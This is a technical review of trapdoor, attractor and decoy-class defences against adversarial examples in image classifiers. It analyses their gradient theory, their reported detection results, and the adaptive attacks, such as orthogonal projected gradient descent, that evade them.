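Suppose the loss is flat for the first 90% of the path and then falls with slope −100. The total drop is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which could turn a confident rejection of class t into a confident acceptance. The average slope is −10, but the slope toward the trapdoor at the clean image is zero, so an attacker starting there follows whatever slopes the classifier has in other directions. The training objective does not rule this out, because it depends only on the model's outputs at the two ends of the path.

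Shan and colleagues illustrate their idea with a hypothetical loss surface on which the trapdoor is a large new local minimum. A minimum attracts a gradient search only from places where the surface slopes toward it. In the example, that region begins nine-tenths of the way to the trapdoor.

The argument would be stronger if the loss along the path were convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. The slope would then be lowest at the start, so h′(0) ≤ h(1) − h(0), and a drop of 10 would require an initial slope of −10 or steeper. Cross-entropy loss is convex along every straight line for a linear classifier, but in general not for a deep network.

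Even for a linear classifier, a trapdoor's effect depends on the attack. Suppose a trapdoor shifts the score by 1 by changing 108 input values by 0.1 each. If those values have equal weights, each weight must have magnitude 1/10.8, or about 0.093. If the other 2,964 weights have magnitude 0.01, the trapdoor's part of the gradient has length 0.96 and the rest has length 0.54. The cosine between the trapdoor's part and the full gradient is 0.87, so an attacker who steps along the gradient moves mostly toward the trapdoor.

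Sign steps again behave differently. With a budget of 8/255, the trapdoor's 108 values contribute about 0.31 to the change in score and the other values contribute 0.93, so three-quarters of the attack's effect comes from ordinary weights.

The rest of the appendix proof also makes assumptions that the premises do not support. Shan and colleagues write the attacked features as g(x + Δ) + γ, assume that γ is small, and drop its derivative because they treat γ as independent of x. But a high cosine similarity does not make γ small, since two vectors can point the same way and have very different lengths. A small γ can also have a large derivative, like the ripple in the previous section, which had a height of only 0.1 but a slope of 10.

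### A gate between the classifier and the trapdoor

Zhang and colleagues constructed a model to show that a working trapdoor need not steer attacks. It has three components. C is the ordinary classifier, W identifies which trapdoor an image contains, and D estimates the probability that it contains any trapdoor at all. The combined model is

M(x) = D(x)W(x) + (1 − D(x))C(x)

The model M meets both training goals. On a clean image D is close to 0, so M gives the classifier's answer, and on a trapdoored image D is close to 1, so M gives the trapdoor's class.

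By the product rule, the gradient for class k has three terms:

∇Mₖ = D∇Wₖ + (1 − D)∇Cₖ + (Wₖ − Cₖ)∇D

Suppose that on a clean image D = 0.01, the gradient of the classifier C has length 1, and the gradient of W has length 10. The first term then has length 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the second has length 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The gate therefore leaves W with about a tenth of the classifier's influence. In the additive design of the previous section, W would have determined almost the whole direction.

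Zhang and colleagues conclude that M's gradient is close to the classifier's because D is small. This conclusion also requires the third term to be small, but a small D does not ensure a small ∇D.

Suppose D is a logistic function of some score u, as in many neural networks that output a single probability. Its gradient is D(1 − D)∇u, or 0.0099∇u at D = 0.01. To raise D from 0.01 to 0.99, u must increase by about 9.2. The 6-by-6 trapdoor moves a CIFAR-10 image an L₂ distance of at most 0.1 × √108, or about 1.04, so u needs an average slope of at least 8.8 along the path. If u has that slope at the clean image, ∇D has a length of about 0.09.

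This is small compared with a classifier gradient of length 1, but a confident classifier's gradient can be much shorter. If C gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and its logit lead has slope 10, the gradient of that probability has length of about 0.01. If W's gradient is again ten times as long, the first two terms have lengths of about 0.001 and 0.01. If W spreads its probability evenly over ten classes when it finds no trapdoor, Wₖ − Cₖ is about −0.9 for the correct class, and the third term has length of about 0.08. The detector then supplies most of the gradient, even though D is only 0.01.

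The third term also leads the attacker toward a trapdoor. An untargeted attacker tries to lower the score of the correct class, and raising D does this because W − C is negative for that class. A targeted attacker tries to raise the score of a class for which C is near zero and W is about 0.1, and raising D does this because W − C is positive. Zhang and colleagues leave this term out of their argument, but it could restore the steering they meant to exclude.

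They also tested the construction by measuring gradients on 10,000 MNIST images. They compared losses computed from the two weighted outputs, DW and (1 − D)C, and found that the gradient from the second was larger. They attributed it to the classifier. But both outputs depend on D:

∇(DWₖ) = D∇Wₖ + Wₖ∇D

∇((1 − D)Cₖ) = (1 − D)∇Cₖ − Cₖ∇D

On a clean image, C is close to 1 for the correct class, so most of the detector's gradient belongs to the second output. That output could have the larger gradient because of either the classifier or the detector, and measuring ∇D separately would show which.

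A different gate removes the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues did not test this one. Let q(x) be a score that is near 0 on clean images and at least 1 on trapdoored ones, and set

D(x) = min(1, max(0, 10q(x) − 9))

A ReLU network can compute this function from q. When q is below 0.9, D and its gradient are exactly zero, so M has the same output and gradient as C. At q = 1, M equals W and the trapdoor works. An attacker who starts from a clean image and keeps q below 0.9 takes the same steps as on an undefended classifier. Most attacks on C would stay below 0.9, because C's gradient has no particular connection to the trapdoor pattern.

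Even a trapdoor that works perfectly therefore cannot guarantee steering. The construction also shows a risk in designing attractors. Zhang and colleagues note that weighting a watermark decoder by the strength of the watermark in the image would disturb clean predictions less. But it would also suppress the decoder's gradient on clean images, where attacks begin.

### What trained backdoors do to the gradient

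Models like the gated one can exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. Research on backdoors gives some evidence about what networks learn instead, because the owner of a trapdoored model plants the pattern much as an attacker plants a backdoor.

The linear case behaves as the calculation above predicts. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) trained linear classifiers to distinguish two kinds of image, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with a trigger planted in some of the training data. The poisoned classifiers weighted the trigger heavily, so their input gradients were large there too.

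For deep networks, *Gradient Shaping* (2023) comes closest to a theory of when following the gradient leads to the trigger. It studies trigger inversion, in which a defender uses gradient descent to search for a trigger that someone else planted, a search that resembles a targeted attack. The paper relates the search's success to the trigger's effective radius, which is roughly how much noise the trigger tolerates before it stops working. A trigger with zero radius would work only in its exact form, and no gradient would lead to it. A continuous network cannot have such a trigger, but it can have one with a very small radius and a sharp slope nearby, which takes more random starting points to find.

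For a defender who wants to steer attacks, the steepest trapdoor is therefore not always the best. A loss that falls by 10 over the last tenth of the path has a slope of 100 near the trapdoor and zero at the clean image. If the same fall is spread evenly over the whole path, the slope is only 10, but the attacker meets it at the first step. *Gradient Shaping* used this connection for the opposite purpose, to plant backdoors that are more likely to evade inversion. A defender might include fainter versions of the trapdoor in training, so that the model begins to respond earlier on the path.

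Two models can respond to the same trigger and still have different gradients. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared backdoors learned from poisoned data with backdoors that an attacker builds by hand, running 100 steps of L₂ PGD on 16 test images for each model. The altered images contained visible trigger patterns for the poisoned models but not for the handcrafted ones. Even a visible pattern may not work as a trigger. On CIFAR-10, patches cropped from the altered images had success rates of only 14–18% in all the backdoored models, not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten equally common classes.

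Other experiments suggest that poisoning changes the course of attacks. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the features of untargeted adversarial examples changed significantly once the model had a backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks on clean images ended disproportionately often in the backdoor's class. Attacks that started from triggered images needed many more PGD steps to change the label. But an attack can end in the backdoor's class without producing the trigger's features, which a trapdoor detector depends on.

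*Trap-MID* (2024), a later trapdoor defence, gives no stronger guarantee about the attacker's path. It uses trapdoors against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data from a model. Its analysis also requires naturalness, which limits how far the distribution of trapdoored inputs may differ from that of real ones, but it does not guarantee that a trapdoor will always mislead an attack.

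These results make steering plausible for backdoors learned from poisoned data, but they do not prove that training will make a trapdoor dominate the input gradient. An owner can check this by computing the cosine between the attack gradient and the direction to the trapdoor, first on clean images and then at points along the attack's path. Zhang and colleagues made the clean-image measurement for their additive watermark model and found that, on MNIST test images, the cosine between the gradient and the direction to the nearest attractor was above 0.8.

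## Experiments with attackers who do not know of the defence

A static attacker does not try to avoid the defence, so experiments with static attackers test steering under the conditions that favour it most. For trapdoors, these experiments also provide evidence of steering, which the theorems do not provide.

### Six attacks on trapdoored models

Shan and colleagues planted trapdoors in classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from YouTube videos. They ran six attacks, each aimed at a chosen class. Three were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The fourth, Elastic Net, is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the image. The fifth, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces any layer that has no usable gradient with a smooth stand-in. The sixth, Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation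 (SPSA), estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at randomly altered inputs.

The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every class and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy without trapdoors | Clean accuracy with trapdoors | Detection rate, lowest to highest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1–100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6–98.3% |
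| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0–100% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8–100% |

Before the detector was applied, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on models without trapdoors. The trapdoors therefore made attacks detectable but did little to prevent them. If the lowest detection rate, 94%, holds among the attempts that fooled the classifier, at most 6% of all attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

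False alarms are a bigger problem for ordinary users than the loss of clean accuracy. At this threshold the detector flags one clean image in twenty, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04 points. A stricter threshold that flags one clean image in fifty lowered the worst detection rate to 88.3%.

Any attack aimed at a class might push the network's features toward that class's usual pattern, so a high detection rate alone does not show that the trapdoor caused the resemblance. Shan and colleagues therefore compared the trapdoored model with a traffic-sign model that had no trapdoor. Attacked images had visibly higher cosine similarity to the trapdoor's signature than clean images did in the trapdoored model, but the two groups showed no clear difference in the ordinary model. Detection on the traffic signs also failed when the training set held fewer than about three trapdoored images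 for every hundred clean ones, because the network no longer learned the trapdoor.

The detector caught every PGD attack on CIFAR-10, even though PGD's budget was only about a third of the largest change that a trapdoor can make to a value. Evidently the attacks could produce the trapdoor's features without reproducing the trapdoor exactly, by using a faint or partial version of the pattern or some other change with the same effect on the later layers.

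Detection was slightly better on average when the model had a trapdoor for only one class, although the lowest rate was 93.8%. Averaged over the six attacks, going from one trapdoor to 1,283 lowered detection by about 0.8 points on the face model, and going from one to ten lowered it by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between trapdoors and say that it shows most in the face model, but their figures show a larger loss on CIFAR-10. The number of trapdoors therefore does not explain the loss, and the defence may extend to many classes more easily than they feared.

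### Why high-confidence attacks were easier to detect

A standard way to evade detectors is to raise κ, the margin by which the target class must outscore the others in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Shan and colleagues tested this against their trapdoor detector and, for comparison, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data near an input occupy. The comparison detector's detection rate fell from between 81% and 91% at κ = 0 to below 2% at κ = 50. The trapdoor detector caught 97–100% of attacks as κ rose from 0 to 100, and all of them when κ was above 80.

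Shan and colleagues explain that a high-confidence attack is less likely to stop in a local minimum and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the trapdoor provides. Because the attack needs the wrong class to lead the correct one by a large margin, it has to continue past small weaknesses near the starting image, where a search that needs only a tie could end. Training the model with the trapdoor creates a route to such a lead.

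The geometry of the features gives a further reason. Suppose an image's ordinary features form a vector of length 1, and the attack adds a vector of length s along the trapdoor's signature, at right angles to the first. The cosine similarity between the result and the signature is

s / √(1 + s²)

Detection rises from 0.71 at s = 1 to 0.95 at s = 3. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so an attack that relies on the trapdoor can widen its margin by increasing s, which also brings the features closer to the signature. An attack that relied on some other weakness would add features in another direction, and more confidence would make it harder to detect. The rise in detection is therefore evidence that the attacks used the trapdoors.

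The lower end of the reported range is less certain than the trend. At the default setting of κ = 0, the main results give detection rates of 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 95.6% on the traffic signs, both below 97%.

### Measuring gradient dominance directly

In the trapdoor experiments, the evidence of steering is where attacks end. Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient itself. They could do this because their watermark decoder and classifier are separate networks. They passed 10,000 MNIST test images through both and summed the absolute values of each network's output, then those of the gradient of its loss for the correct class. The classifier had much larger outputs, but the decoder had much larger gradients.

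Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the gradient pointed towards the attractors, since a large gradient pointing elsewhere would not help the defender. For each image, they found the nearest attractor and computed the cosine between the direction to it and the direction an attacker would move to reach that attractor's class. The cosine was above 0.8 in the combined model and clearly lower in the original classifier.

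The figure agrees with the theory of the QIM decoder. Under simple assumptions, the cosine between that decoder's gradient and the direction to the attractor is about 0.87. If the classifier's gradient is at right angles to both, the cosine for the combined model is 0.87 × r/√(1 + r²), where r is the length of the decoder's gradient divided by the length of the classifier's. This equals 0.8 when r is about 2.4. The estimate is rough because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white and the decoder used two step widths.

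The measurement covers only clean images, where an attack takes its first step, and only the class of the nearest attractor, the target most favourable to steering. An attacker who sees only the final label follows a different slope, the change in the share of nearby points that the model assigns to a class. For that slope, a little more than half the images had a cosine of at least 0.1. Two random directions among MNIST's 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the pull on such an attacker is detectable but weak.

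### Stalled searches and marked ones

Zhang and colleagues then ran 18 standard attacks on the defended models, ten untargeted and eight targeted. An attempt can fail to change the classifier's answer, fool the classifier but trigger the detector, or fool the classifier without triggering the detector. The table separates these outcomes for several attacks, again at a false positive rate of 5%, and its last three columns add up to 100%.

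| Attack and dataset | Success on undefended model | Failed on defended model | Fooled it, flagged | Fooled it, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MNIST | 100% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, MNIST | 80.8% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Untargeted momentum (UMIFGSM), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
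| Targeted momentum (TMIFGSM), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| OptMargin (OM), MNIST | 100% | 3.6% | 84.6% | 11.8% |
| OptMargin (OM), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 81.9% | 18.1% |

PGD never got past the defence on either dataset, but the CIFAR-10 result is more trustworthy than the MNIST one. On MNIST the search usually stalled, so PGD's 93.1% failure rate reflects the limits of this version of the attack as much as the strength of the defence. OptMargin, which is not bound by PGD's fixed budget, fooled the same model 96.4% of the time. The detector caught every PGD attack that fooled the MNIST model, but these were only 6.9% of attempts and may not resemble the successes of a better search. On CIFAR-10 the detector was tested on almost the full set of attacks, so its perfect detection rate is much stronger evidence of steering.

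Several differences between the two tests could explain why only one search stalled. MNIST images lie much further from the decision boundary than CIFAR-10 images, so the search has a longer path and more chances to get stuck. On undefended models, Zhang and colleagues' attack that uses only the final label needed an average distortion of 1.38 on MNIST and 0.102 on CIFAR-10. Each PGD step was also larger on MNIST, where it moved a pixel by 0.05 of the intensity range (about 13 levels), compared with 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) on CIFAR-10. The finer of the decoder's two patterns reverses its slope every three levels, so a step on MNIST jumped over several reversals and a step on CIFAR-10 usually did not. Because the experiments changed all these things at once, it is not possible to tell which mattered.

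The budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The larger budget helped the attacker fool the classifier, but it may also have helped the detector, since an attack that moves the input further toward an attractor is easier to detect. However, the detector also did well against attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest boundary of a linear approximation to the model, fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier 99.5% of the time, and the detector caught 98.1% of those successful attacks.

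The direct gradient measurements come from MNIST, where PGD mostly stalled, but the best evidence of marking comes from CIFAR-10. Zhang, Fang and Chang partly addressed this mismatch in their later work on adaptive attractors, where they found that the attractors accounted for most of the score change in successful CIFAR-10 attacks.

#### Attacks that average the gradient

The attacks that most often got past the detector average over several points instead of relying on the slope at one. Momentum attacks move along a running average of the gradients from earlier steps, which helps a search escape local minima. OptMargin looks for adversarial examples that keep their wrong label when small random changes are added. In these tests it checked 20 such changes at once, so it responded to the average surface over a neighbourhood. Both kinds of averaging weaken the decoder's short-range pull.

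The decoder's wider pattern, which Zhang and colleagues weighted more heavily, may be why detection stayed above 80%. But detection was still lower than the near-perfect results against PGD, even though none of these attackers knew there was anything to average away.

At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector still caught 99.9% of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. But the undetected success rate of the untargeted momentum attack rose from 8.3% to 13.7%, and that of the targeted version from 10.4% to 18.9%.

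For inputs flagged as targeted attacks, the defence tries to recover the original class by taking the classifier's own top class, which should be correct if the attack moved only the decoder. On CIFAR-10 the recovered class was correct for 97.8% of flagged Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 22.7% of flagged targeted momentum attacks. Most of the flagged momentum attacks therefore probably fooled the classifier as well, while disturbing the decoder enough to trigger an alarm. Detection alone does not show whether an attack followed the decoder almost entirely or followed both components.

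The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. With the detector set to a false positive rate of 0.5% and the recovery step on, accuracy was 98.6% on MNIST and 89.6% on CIFAR-10.

### How many independent tests?

Ten of the 18 attacks are versions of the sign step that differ in their target, starting point, number of steps or use of momentum. If a steep added component steers one of these ten, it will probably steer most of the others, so the 18 attacks provide fewer than 18 independent tests of the defence.

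BPDA is designed to get around layers without a usable gradient. Neither defence depends on such layers, so BPDA computes the same thing as PGD. Shan and colleagues ran both attacks with the same budget, step size and number of steps, and on CIFAR-10 they detected 99.4% of BPDA attacks and 100% of PGD attacks. The BPDA test is close to a repeat of the PGD test, though they describe BPDA as the strongest known attack and present its detection as a separate success. SPSA does not use backpropagation, but it estimates the slope of the same outputs, so it is also led to the trapdoor or attractor.

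The attack settings were also modest. Zhang and colleagues took most of theirs from DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. They acknowledge that DEEPSEC has been criticised in print and that its results may favour the defender. They used corrected versions of the attacks, but PGD took only 15 steps. The detector caught every successful attack from a second PGD configuration with 100 steps, on both datasets, which partly addresses this concern.

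Both attractor datasets and three of the four trapdoor datasets have images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The fourth trapdoor dataset, used for the face model, has 224-by-224 images. That model has over 25 million parameters, and the trapdoors worked about as well in this task as in the smaller ones. Neither study tested a general image classifier as large as those trained on ImageNet.

The two studies also do not confirm each other, because Zhang and colleagues copy the trapdoor figures from Shan and colleagues instead of training a trapdoored model of their own. Xu's 2023 master's dissertation, *Improvement of trapdoored model to catch adversarial attacks on neural networks*, builds on the trapdoor method. It uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts worse candidates to avoid getting stuck, to choose trapdoors whose features differ as much as possible from those of clean images.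 The abstract reports better detection of PGD, Elastic Net and Carlini-Wagner attacks but gives no figures, so it adds little evidence beyond suggesting that someone else could make trapdoors work.

### Target Training: a decoy class for every class

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) proposes Target Training, a method for steering attacks without the detector that trapdoors and attractors need. The network has 2k outputs for k classes. Each image appears twice in its training batch, once with its true label i and once with the designated label i + k. The two copies are identical, so the network learns to divide the probability between the two labels. To classify an image, the defender adds the two probabilities for each class and chooses the class with the largest total.

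An untargeted attacker wants the smallest change that makes some other class the most probable. The designated class is only a slight change away, so the attack in effect becomes a targeted attack on a class that the defender has chosen. In one of Lindqvist's examples, the network gave an image of the digit 3 a probability of 0.776 for class 3 and 0.224 for the designated class, 13. After a Carlini-Wagner attack, the probabilities were 0.492 and 0.508. The attack had made class 13 the most probable, but the two probabilities still added up to 1 and the defender's answer was still 3.

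The search goes to the designated label because that label and the true one dominate the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is again p − e, where p is the vector of output probabilities and e is 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. If the two labels share the probability equally, the entries are −0.5 for the true label, +0.5 for the designated one and almost zero for the rest. Nearly all of the input gradient therefore comes from the difference between these two logits, so the defence achieves gradient dominance without a separate decoder.

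Target Training reportedly performed very well against attacks that seek the smallest change. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner L₂ attack with 1,000 iterations was 85.6%, compared with 8.8% for an undefended network. Its accuracy rose to 86.2% with 100,000 iterations, as one would expect if a better search finds the designated class more precisely. Under DeepFool, its accuracy was 86.6%. These figures exceed the undefended network's 84.3% on clean images because Target Training also raised clean accuracy, to 86.7%.

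Target Training has two stated limits. Lindqvist excludes targeted attacks, since an attacker who wants a particular wrong class has no reason to accept the designated one. Attacks such as PGD and FGSM do not try to minimise the change to the input, so a duplicate at distance zero may not draw them to the designated class. Against these attacks, the method replaces the duplicates with adversarial examples from the expected attack, which requires the defender to know the attack in advance. Training this way lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 76% and 78%.

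*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) tested the method again, this time adding each pair together in a final layer of the network, so the complete model had ten outputs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3% under an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 84.2% in the earlier paper. Under PGD it was 7.1%, below the 10.9% of an undefended network. Accuracy stayed near 85% under the L₂ Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool.

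Lindqvist attributes the PGD result to the small size of the network, but another experiment in the same paper suggests a different cause. When the attacker removed the final layer, computed PGD examples from the 20 outputs beneath it, and submitted them to the complete model, accuracy was 76.3%. With the same method, accuracy under the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack returned to 84.2%. The network was the same size as in the original tests, and only the outputs that the attacker differentiated had changed.

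The difference comes from the loss on the complete model, −ln(pᵢ + pᵢ₊ₖ), which does not change when probability moves from one label of the pair to the other. The gradient therefore loses the component that dominated it, which exchanged probability between the two labels, and the remaining gradient points toward classes that are actually wrong. It may be tiny when the network is confident, but PGD uses only its sign.

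It is less clear why the L₂ Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool still failed. Lindqvist ran these two attacks with the CleverHans library, and ran PGD and the L∞ attack with a different one. The Carlini-Wagner result was 84.8% with the final layer and 84.7% without it, and the DeepFool result was 86.6% both times. CleverHans may have read the 20 raw scores beneath the final layer in both tests, in which case these attacks never used the summed outputs. Running them explicitly on the ten summed outputs would settle the question.

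Target Training's decoys are in the 20 outputs, so removing the final layer steers an attack towards them. An attacker who does not know of the defence and runs PGD on the complete model avoids them. Lindqvist nevertheless presents the attack without the final layer as the adaptive one and concludes that Target Training withstands it.

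## Experiments with attackers who know of the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence redirects the search can change whatever the redirection depends on. Shan and colleagues distinguish two such attackers. A skilled attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the detector compares features, but not what the patterns are. An oracle attacker also knows each pattern's shape, position and strength, and so can compute its signature.

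Shan and colleagues first considered attackers who try to find the trapdoors or remove them. Backdoor detectors typically look for one class that is unusually easy to reach from all the others. Neural Cleanse, one such detector, fails when more than 36% of the classes have a backdoor. Shan and colleagues gave every class a trapdoor, so no class stood out, and Neural Cleanse found none of them. They also tried pruning, which deletes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, but the model's accuracy on clean images dropped by more than 32%.

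The attacks that succeeded left the trapdoors in place and changed the objective of the search.

### A penalty for resembling the signature

The detector flags an image whose features are too similar to the trapdoor's signature S. An attacker who knows S can include that similarity in the attack objective:

maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · cos(g(x + δ), S), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term rewards misclassification, the second penalises similarity to the signature, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The two terms conflict when a trapdoor dominates the gradient, because the change that raises the loss fastest also raises similarity to the signature.

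In an image with two coordinates, let the first lead to the trapdoor and the second to an ordinary weakness of the classifier. If the gradient of the loss is (6, 1) and the gradient of the similarity is (1, 0), an attacker who uses no penalty moves almost entirely toward the trapdoor. Subtracting λ times the similarity gradient with λ = 6 gives (0, 1), which leads straight to the ordinary weakness. With λ = 3 the result is (3, 1), still mostly toward the trapdoor, and with λ = 9 it is (−3, 1), mostly away from it. The best λ depends on the relative size of the two gradients, which changes as the attacker alters the image, so one fixed value may not suit the whole search.

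In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) tested this objective on an early version of the trapdoor defence. He notes that Shan and colleagues had already tried the same objective. Their strongest adaptive attack left the detector with an AUC of 0.76, even with a perturbation budget 6.3 times larger than usual. Carlini used a budget of 8/255 and 100 gradient steps. He tuned λ by hand, finding 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. The AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. He could not explain why his attack succeeded where theirs had failed. Since competent researchers can get opposite results with the same objective, a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

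#### Alternating between the two goals

Carlini then removed λ. If the classifier still gives the right answer, his improved attack takes a step that raises the loss. If the classifier is already wrong, the step lowers the similarity to the signature instead. The attack therefore never uses its budget on a goal that the image already meets.

These steps can undo each other, since the steps that raise the loss often raise the similarity too. Carlini therefore removed from each loss step the part that would change the similarity. If u is the gradient of the loss and v the gradient of the similarity, the attacker steps along

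u − v (u · v) / ‖v‖²

This vector is at right angles to v, so a small enough step along it leaves the similarity almost unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, u = (6, 1) and v = (1, 0), and the result is (0, 1). The projection has removed everything the trapdoor contributed, and the attacker did not have to know how large that contribution was. (Carlini's printed formula divides by the product of the two lengths instead of ‖v‖², which gives a right angle only when u and v are equally long. His description of the method requires the version above.)

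Gradient dominance does not protect against this projection, which removes the trapdoor's gradient even if the defender makes it a hundred times as large, provided that v points in the same direction. The rest of u leads to the adversarial examples that the classifier would have had without the trapdoor.

The improved attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the attacked ones. Carlini finished two and a half hours after first looking at the code, and he published a recording of the work.

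An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. At 0.02, it ranks the attacked image as more suspicious in only 2% of random clean-attacked pairs. The attack had lowered the similarity so far that its images resembled the signature less than clean images do. The defender could also flag images with too little similarity. That would catch these images, but an attacker who knew of the second threshold could stop lowering the similarity once it reached the normal range.

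#### The oracle attack on MNIST

Carlini also worked with Shan and colleagues on two attacks in the final version of their paper. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker knows the trapdoor exactly, computes its signature, and searches for an adversarial example whose features are as far from that signature as possible. The search ran for 10,000 steps instead of stopping when progress slowed.

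The attack fooled almost every MNIST model without the detector, and nearly 90% of attempts still succeeded when the detector was added. Static attackers had succeeded at most about 6% of the time against the same kind of defence.

### Learning the signature from successful attacks

The defender might hope to keep the signature secret, but an attacker with the model's weights can estimate it. Ordinary attacks on a trapdoored model produce images whose features resemble the signature. The attacker can therefore run a standard attack on many images and average the features of the results:

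S̃ = average of g(A(x)) over many images x

A(x) is the adversarial example that the standard attack produces from x. The attacker then repeats the penalised search with S̃ in place of S. Shan and colleagues call this the vault attack.

Averaging the features of attacked images gives a more accurate estimate of the trapdoor's signature when the trapdoor steers ordinary attacks more strongly. Suppose each image's features have a cosine of 0.8 with the signature, and the component perpendicular to the signature varies independently from image to image. The perpendicular component is then 0.75 times as long as the component along the signature. Averaging 100 images reduces this ratio to about 0.075, which raises the cosine between the estimate and the signature to 0.997. Errors shared by all the attacked images would not average out, so a real estimate would be less accurate.

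The vault attack also broke the basic defence, which had one trapdoor per class and a detector that used every neuron. If a class has several trapdoors, a single averaged signature may match none of them, so the attacker clusters the results and estimates a signature from each cluster. The attacker was assumed to know the number of trapdoors. These estimates were worse, so the detector caught more of the attacks, but Shan and colleagues expected that more effort would improve the estimates.

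Zhang and colleagues had a related concern, that averaging many marked images could reveal a trapdoor, because it adds the same pattern to every image, like the simplest kind of digital watermark. Their QIM decoder pushes a pixel up or down depending on its starting value, so averaging the changes would mostly cancel them. However, the pixels would still tend to end near codewords for the same message. An attacker might recover the message from the final pixel values modulo the codeword spacing, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

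Carlini gives another argument against relying on a secret signature. Suppose that, for each image, an attacker can find two adversarial examples with perpendicular feature vectors, and submits one at random. Carlini concludes that the detector cannot catch more than half of these attacks, because a single signature cannot resemble both vectors. This holds only if the detection threshold is above about 0.71. A signature halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a detector with a lower threshold could catch both.

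### Random neuron sampling and its failure

Shan and colleagues responded to these attacks by computing the similarity from a random sample of neurons. The attacker lowers the similarity over all the neurons, but the detector checks only a few, and the defender can choose new ones at any time.

A small sample of neurons gives a noisy estimate of the full cosine similarity, which uses every neuron in the layer. Suppose the detector samples 26 neurons, about 5% of the 512 in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model. If the activations behave like independent random numbers, the sampled similarity typically differs from the full similarity by about 0.2. An image whose full similarity is just below the threshold may pass with one sample and fail with the next. The noise also affects clean images, so the defender must raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate.

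With 5% of the neurons, the oracle attack's undetected success rate on MNIST fell from nearly 90% to 40%. Sampling and multiple trapdoors together reduced the vault attack's rate to below 40%. These figures are imprecise because each comes from ten attacks on each of five models. With 50 independent attempts, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%, and even 26% would be a high failure rate for a security measure.

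An attacker can overcome the noise by lowering the full similarity further. If the similarity is 0.6 below the threshold, a random error of 0.2 will rarely matter. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues broke the repaired defence on CIFAR-10 with a general version of Carlini's alternating attack, described in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They targeted a randomly chosen wrong class each time, which is harder than accepting any wrong class.

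A single sign step, run first as a check, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%, and the detector recognised the attacked images with an AUC of 0.994, so the defence still steered simple attacks. The orthogonal attack, however, succeeded undetected 100% of the time with the detector at a false positive rate of 5%. It needed to change each input value by at most 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 intensity levels. Shan and colleagues had reported a success rate of 2% at that limit. They confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded their detector.

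Bryniarski and colleagues also set the detector to flag half of all clean images, which is too strict for practical use. The table shows how much the projection mattered at this setting.

| Attack on the repaired trapdoor defence, CIFAR-10 | Undetected success, 5% false positives | Undetected success, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating steps, budget 0.01 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Alternating steps with projection, budget 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
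| Alternating steps, budget 0.031 | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Alternating steps with projection, budget 0.031 | 100% | 92% |

Both attacks passed the detector at the usual threshold, but the projected one produced images that looked much less suspicious. This wide margin would explain why random sampling gave so little protection. The paper's text reports more than 99.9% success at 50% false positives, which contradicts the 92–93% in its own table.

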